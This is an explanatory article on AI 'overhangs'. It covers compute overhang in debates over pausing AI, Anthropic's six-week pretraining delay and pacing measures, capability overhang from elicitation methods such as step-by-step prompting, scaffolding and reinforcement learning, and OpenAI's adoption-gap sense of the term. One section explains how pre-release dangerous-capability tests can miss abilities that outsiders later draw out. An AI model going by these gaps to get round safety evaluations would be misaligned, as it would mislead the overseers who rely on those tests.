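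Yudkowsky and Soares object that small steps in computing power need not produce small steps in ability. Human intelligence evolved gradually, but still too fast for other animals to adapt. In the same way, an AI that needed a significant fraction of the world's computers might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter-than-human AIs to run instead. Computing has plenty of room to become more efficient, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. Even without such gains, if training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, the training cluster could run many copies. They also consider it close to a non sequitur to argue that producing more capable AIs sooner will teach people how to make them safe.

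This is a strong reply to Altman, who used the argument to justify moving fast, but it is weaker against the fifth premise. If abilities do appear suddenly at certain thresholds, a large jump could carry developers past one with even less warning.

Defenders of a pause also point out that its main effect is extra time and that the overhang is a side effect. They say anyone who thinks the overhang outweighs the extra time should show this for a particular policy. The extra time is most valuable if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause.

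A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose that after a two-year pause, developers make up the missed two years of progress in six months. Without the pause, safety researchers would have had 24 months with steadily improving models. With it they have 24 months with the old models and then six with improving ones. If a month with the old models is worth a fraction *v* of a month with improving ones, the pause gives them more useful time when

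24*v* + 6 > 24, or *v* > 0.75.

If catching up takes 18 months, *v* only has to exceed 0.25. Defenders of a pause expect catching up to take a long time because many of the missed steps depend on one another. Their opponents think *v* is low, and argue that safety researchers achieved little before GPT-3 because they had no general system to study. But during a pause that began now, safety researchers would still have today's models, which are far better subjects than anything available then.

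Bostrom and Stein-Perlman think time becomes more valuable as AI approaches dangerous levels, because researchers can then study something close to the system they are worried about. This is an argument for pausing late, but a late pause has its own overhang. If a company has already trained the dangerous model and still has the training cluster, it can run many copies as soon as the pause ends.

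### What Altman may have meant

Some of this dispute arises because people define the term differently. In *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), Stein-Perlman reports that friends gave different answers when asked what "hardware overhang" meant. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists, which is close to the meaning Bostrom made familiar in 2014. Stein-Perlman thinks this concept is not useful, because human-level AI would need very little hardware if the methods were good enough. Stein-Perlman prefers to define overhang as the extent to which developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. By that measure, the sixfold increase in the earlier example is an overhang of 0.8 orders of magnitude.

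Altman's sentence caused similar confusion on LessWrong. One reader could not see how shorter timelines could mean less overhang, because if AGI arrived soon, companies would not yet have trained the largest models they could afford, leaving a lot of room to grow. Another took Altman to mean that if work on AGI stopped for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. The first reader found this reasonable but pointed out that "ten-year timelines" could mean either that researchers work for ten years and succeed at the end, or that they pause for ten years and then succeed almost at once.

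A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post interpreted the overhang in a third way, as the gap between what the first AGI achieves with its computing power and what better algorithms could achieve with the same amount. The commenter thought shorter timelines would clearly shrink this gap.

The term "overhang" can also be used to argue in favor of slowing down. *Frontier Overhangs* (Thompson, 2026), a business analysis, argues that advances in AI models create overhangs and that a slower pace would give the leading companies time to reduce them. In the pause argument, by contrast, the slowdown creates the overhang.

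### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters). Dario Amodei announced the delay in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He called it "very substantial", since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Even so, Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describes stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The reasons it gives there are competition with authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and a belief that companies can build it safely, not the risk of an overhang.

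The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of this delay and of some stronger measures. Most of the results come from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), and the last comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
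| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait of the same kind | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| Cap of 15% on the share of computing power used for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland thinks the first figure is slightly too low. Even so, a delay of 2 to 3 days is only 5 to 7% of six weeks. This is more simply explained by most of Anthropic's progress continuing during the pause than by a sudden rush afterward to make up lost time. Its researchers could keep testing ideas and training existing models further. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The estimate therefore shows how little a narrow pause delays progress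 while other research continues. It does not show that the pause makes later progress more dangerous, since Anthropic may have little lost progress to make up.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model, which slows the cycle in which each model helps build the next. But the two-month estimate generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

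Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees an important difference between such measures and a pause. Leicht thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position, whereas pacing means choosing a speed and adjusting it as conditions change. Pacing is therefore less likely to end abruptly, but it still could. In Larsen and Dean's example of how a company might divide its computing power, 64% goes to capabilities research. If a government imposed their 15% cap and later abolished it overnight, the company could more than quadruple the computing power it uses for capabilities research without buying any chips.

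## Abilities that trained models have but do not yet show

A capability overhang exists when a trained model has abilities that people do not yet have a way to draw out, a process researchers call elicitation. Sometimes a better-worded prompt is enough. In other cases the model needs more thinking time, light further training, or scaffolding, which is software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. New elicitation methods often need no new chips, so they can spread as fast as people can copy them.

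Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an early user of the phrase. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, he wrote that the model "has a capability overhang", as GPT-3 had before it. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog. Clark argued that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could do, so nobody knew all the ways people might misuse it.

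### One added sentence

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after each question they put to a version of GPT-3. The model then wrote out its reasoning, and a second prompt gave this reasoning back to the model and asked for the final answer. With no change to the model's parameters, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set.

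The sentence helps because a network does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to answer at once, it can do very little work on the problem. Writing out the steps gives it more computation and lets it build on its own intermediate results. The sentence should therefore help little on problems that need only one step. Kojima and colleagues found no real improvement on two sets of easy arithmetic problems, and on one test of common sense, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

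Some of these gains come from the wording of the test rather than from the model. On StrategyQA, another common-sense test, the added sentence seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But when the researchers changed only the words that asked for the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without any step-by-step reasoning. The original wording had hidden an ability that depended little on reasoning. The gain on MultiArith remained after the same change.

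### Measuring the gain in training compute

A prompt that helps with arithmetic and a tool that helps with web searches are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the enhancement. If *P*(*C*) is the score of a plain model trained with *C* operations and *S* is the score of the enhanced model, the gain is the number *g* for which

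*P*(*gC*) = *S*.

A review of published results covered prompting, tools, scaffolding, methods of choosing among several answers, and methods of generating training data. Most of these enhancements improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, a fivefold increase takes one year and a twentyfold increase takes almost two. Enhancements that required fine-tuning (a short period of further training) typically cost less than 1% of the original training run, so many people who could never afford to train a leading model could afford to improve one.

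The conversion works only where more training compute would have raised the score. Kojima and colleagues tested their sentence on puzzles such as following a coin through four possible flips, where larger models usually do little better than smaller ones. On such a task *P* is almost flat, so *g* can be enormous or may not exist. A gain on one benchmark is also weak evidence of gains elsewhere, and the gains from two enhancements that fix the same weakness do not multiply.

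### From minutes of thought to months

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called the removal of such limits "unhobbling". He argued that GPT-4 already had much of the raw intelligence it needed for many jobs but had no long-term memory, could barely use a computer and mostly answered without working through the problem first. He cited METR's tests of models carrying out tasks on their own. The GPT-4 base model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI first released 20%, and the same base model with better post-training, tools and scaffolding nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner thought unhobbling contributed about as much to progress as larger training runs or better algorithms, though he called it the hardest of the three to quantify.

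He expected an especially large gain from what he called the "test-time compute overhang". If each token is like a word of a person's inner monologue, a model in 2024 could think coherently for a few hundred tokens, or a few minutes. Aschenbrenner assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week, and worked out what longer thought would mean:

| Tokens spent on one problem | Equivalent human working time | Increase in test-time compute |
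|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (models in 2024) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 1 order of magnitude |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Millions | Several months | 4 orders of magnitude |

A 40-hour week has 2,400 minutes, which makes 240,000 tokens, and three million tokens take twelve and a half weeks.

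Aschenbrenner used an experiment by Andy Jones, whose 2020 post on unspent AI budgets had popularised another kind of overhang, to estimate how much it would help a model to think 10,000 times as much. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Jones trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks used a search through possible continuations to help choose their moves. Jones varied the training compute and the size of the search, and found that a network trained with 10 times as much compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during the game.

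Since 15 is about 10^1.18, one order of magnitude of training replaces about 1.18 orders of magnitude of thinking. Four orders of magnitude of thinking are then worth

4 / 1.18 ≈ 3.4 orders of magnitude of training,

or a training run about 2,500 times larger. Aschenbrenner rounded this down to three, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord's rule of thumb, in which ten times more inference is worth about five times more training, gives 2.8.

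Applying the Hex results to language models is a large extrapolation. Jones tried searches of between 1 and 512 positions, a range of 2.7 orders of magnitude, so a figure for four orders of magnitude is an extrapolation even within Hex. Each network also reached a point where more search hardly helped. The search was a separate procedure that every network had trained with, whereas a language model has to produce its own long train of thought. In 2024, models that tried to do this soon lost track of their reasoning or got stuck. Aschenbrenner recognised the problem and explained that the internet contains very few records of everything a person thought during a month's work. He hoped that a modest amount of reinforcement learning would teach models to plan and correct their mistakes, but acknowledged that unhobbling might produce only "expert chatbots".

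### Does reinforcement learning unlock an ability or create one?

OpenAI's chief scientist recalls in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that a project called RLSlow produced the first convincing evidence for the method in mid-2023. The company's first reasoning model, o1, followed in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek then showed how much reinforcement learning alone could improve a pretrained model. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, its R1-Zero model went from solving 15.6% of the problems on the first try to solving 71.0%.

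Aschenbrenner was therefore right that models had a large reserve of unused ability, but it took years to come into use. According to OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), in 2022 leading models could reliably complete tasks that take a human expert about one minute, and by January 2026 they could complete tasks that take more than 30 minutes. The length of these tasks had been doubling about every seven months. By September, Pachocki wrote that reasoning models were carrying out research projects. Larger and better-trained models account for part of this growth, so unhobbling alone produced slower growth. Published results from the year after Aschenbrenner's essay suggest that unhobbling added the equivalent of about half an order of magnitude of training compute. This is close to what he expected, but the plausible range runs from 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude.

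Pachocki describes the 2023 result as "unlocking" the capability of pretrained models to form their own chains of thought, which implies that the ability was already there. One way to check is to let the pretrained model try the same problem many times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 tries. If reinforcement learning then raises *p* to 70%, it has made an existing ability reliable. If the pretrained model would have needed a billion tries, it makes more sense to say that training created the ability.

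The difference is one of degree, and for an overhang the amount of extra training matters more than the choice of word. Davidson and colleagues had in mind fine-tuning that takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original run. xAI reportedly used about as much computing power for Grok 4's reinforcement learning as for its pretraining. When drawing out an ability takes as much computing power as training the model did, copying a technique is no longer enough. The first reasoning models used up a true capability overhang, but much of what reinforcement learning has added since looks more like ordinary, expensive progress.

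### How much is still hidden?

Some critics of AI companies think the overhang is large and that almost everyone underestimates it. Companies rush to the next model before learning what the current one can do. People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after OpenAI released it, and in three years they will probably know much better how to use today's models. If so, a model may already be well past a danger threshold by the time testers notice it has reached one.

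Others think the gap has shrunk or held steady since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning now brings out many of the abilities that are easy to elicit, at least on tasks that resemble those in training. On this view, spending far more on inference might reveal abilities that would otherwise appear 6 to 12 months later, but would cost too much to be practical. Better scaffolding also seems to add less than it once did. On SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 solved about 67% with a minimal scaffold and 74% with a better one. Aschenbrenner reported that scaffolding had raised GPT-4's score from about 2% to between 14% and 23%. Even people who hold this view accept that models may still have considerable undiscovered ability on messy tasks, where success is hard to check.

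A more recent experiment seems to support them. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 built scaffolds for weaker ones. GPT-5.4-mini's average score rose from 0.488 to 0.750, while Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started higher, rose only from 0.761 to 0.871. The extra instructions sometimes led the stronger model to give wrong answers to questions it would otherwise have got right.

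But a model that starts at 0.761 has less room to improve. The scaffolds removed 51% of the weaker model's errors and 46% of the stronger model's, which is almost the same share, so the result is only weak evidence that better models have fewer hidden abilities. It also shows that AI can now do some of the elicitation, which should make hidden abilities easier to find.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap. They ran 21 models on 16 benchmarks, ten times per question, and compared the best single model on each benchmark with what an ideal system could get from all 21. Always sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would reduce errors by 54%. If every model made ten attempts and a perfect judge picked a correct answer whenever there was one, errors would fall by 82%.

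The paper's subtitle misleadingly describes this as benchmarks missing 82% of model performance. Average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 95.2%, while the average cost rises about 55-fold, not counting the cost of the judge. A perfect judge can also raise the score by picking lucky guesses. On GPQA Diamond, a science test with four options per question, the pool of models scores 100% with one attempt per model. If 21 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 99.8% of the time.

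The figures therefore describe what a group of models could do with an ideal judge, not how much unused ability any one model has. They are more informative in fields where a real judge exists, such as programming, where a programmer can run tests on ten versions of a program and keep one that passes. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rises from 40.8% to 74.2%, though the cost per task rises from about $2.60 to $123.

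### Testing a model only once

Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, explain why such a test can become out of date while the model stays the same. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, not OpenAI's chief executive.) Their paper is an argument with examples, not an experiment. It separates three sources of later improvement:

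- *Inference gain* comes from more computing power per task. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.
- *Systems gain* comes from tools, scaffolding and narrow fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combines a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a software flaw unknown to the software's makers.
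- *Asset gain* comes from things the testers do not have, such as classified data or a government's weapons expertise.

A developer can try to anticipate all three, but it has limited time and money, while thousands of outsiders can keep experimenting for years. Once one of them finds a good scaffold, others can freely copy it. In METR's GPT-4 results, a tester who stopped at the released version would have recorded a success rate of 20%, but the same base model later reached nearly 40%.

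One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve, and many of the most striking demonstrations used leading models. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if that limit stays fixed, cheap additions let more people reach a dangerous level of capability. They suggest that developers ask what someone with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, retest when new methods appear, and try to forecast the size of the overhang. Retesting helps most when the developer still controls the model and can add safeguards. A developer that has published the weights may learn of a dangerous ability but cannot recall the model.

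### When everyone knows what the model can do

In January 2026, OpenAI began to use "capability overhang" in a different sense, to describe an adoption gap. In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, the term means that most people use AI tools for much less than the tools could do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) compares what AI can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) describes a gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

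To measure capability overhang, OpenAI counted the reasoning tokens its models generated for ChatGPT Plus subscribers. A user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. Among monthly active users with paid company accounts, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

The sevenfold figure is a poor measure even of adoption. Some people need more help with hard problems than others, so heavy users would use AI far more than typical users even if everyone used it as much as was worthwhile. If all users doubled their use, the ratio would stay at seven. OpenAI, which sells the tools and wants people to use them more, acknowledges in a footnote that the comparison does not measure the limit of what they can do.

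An adoption gap differs from an undiscovered ability because some people already know how to use the ability. Suppose an accountant pays for ChatGPT but has never given it a spreadsheet. OpenAI advertises the data-analysis tool, testers have measured what it can do, and a colleague could show the accountant how to use it in five minutes. By contrast, before anyone had thought of step-by-step prompts, GPT-3's heaviest users got the same poor answers to arithmetic problems as everyone else. More practice with the usual prompts would not have helped, and a safety test would have missed the ability too. When researchers published the method, the capability overhang shrank, but the adoption gap grew because most people had not yet tried the method.

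An adoption gap usually closes slowly, as people learn new habits and companies reorganise their work. Aschenbrenner thought it might close much faster. Fitting a limited model into a company takes so much effort that many firms may still be working on it when a far more capable AI arrives that can join a team like a remote employee. Firms could then skip most of the reorganisation, and the economic effects of several generations of AI would arrive at nearly the same time.
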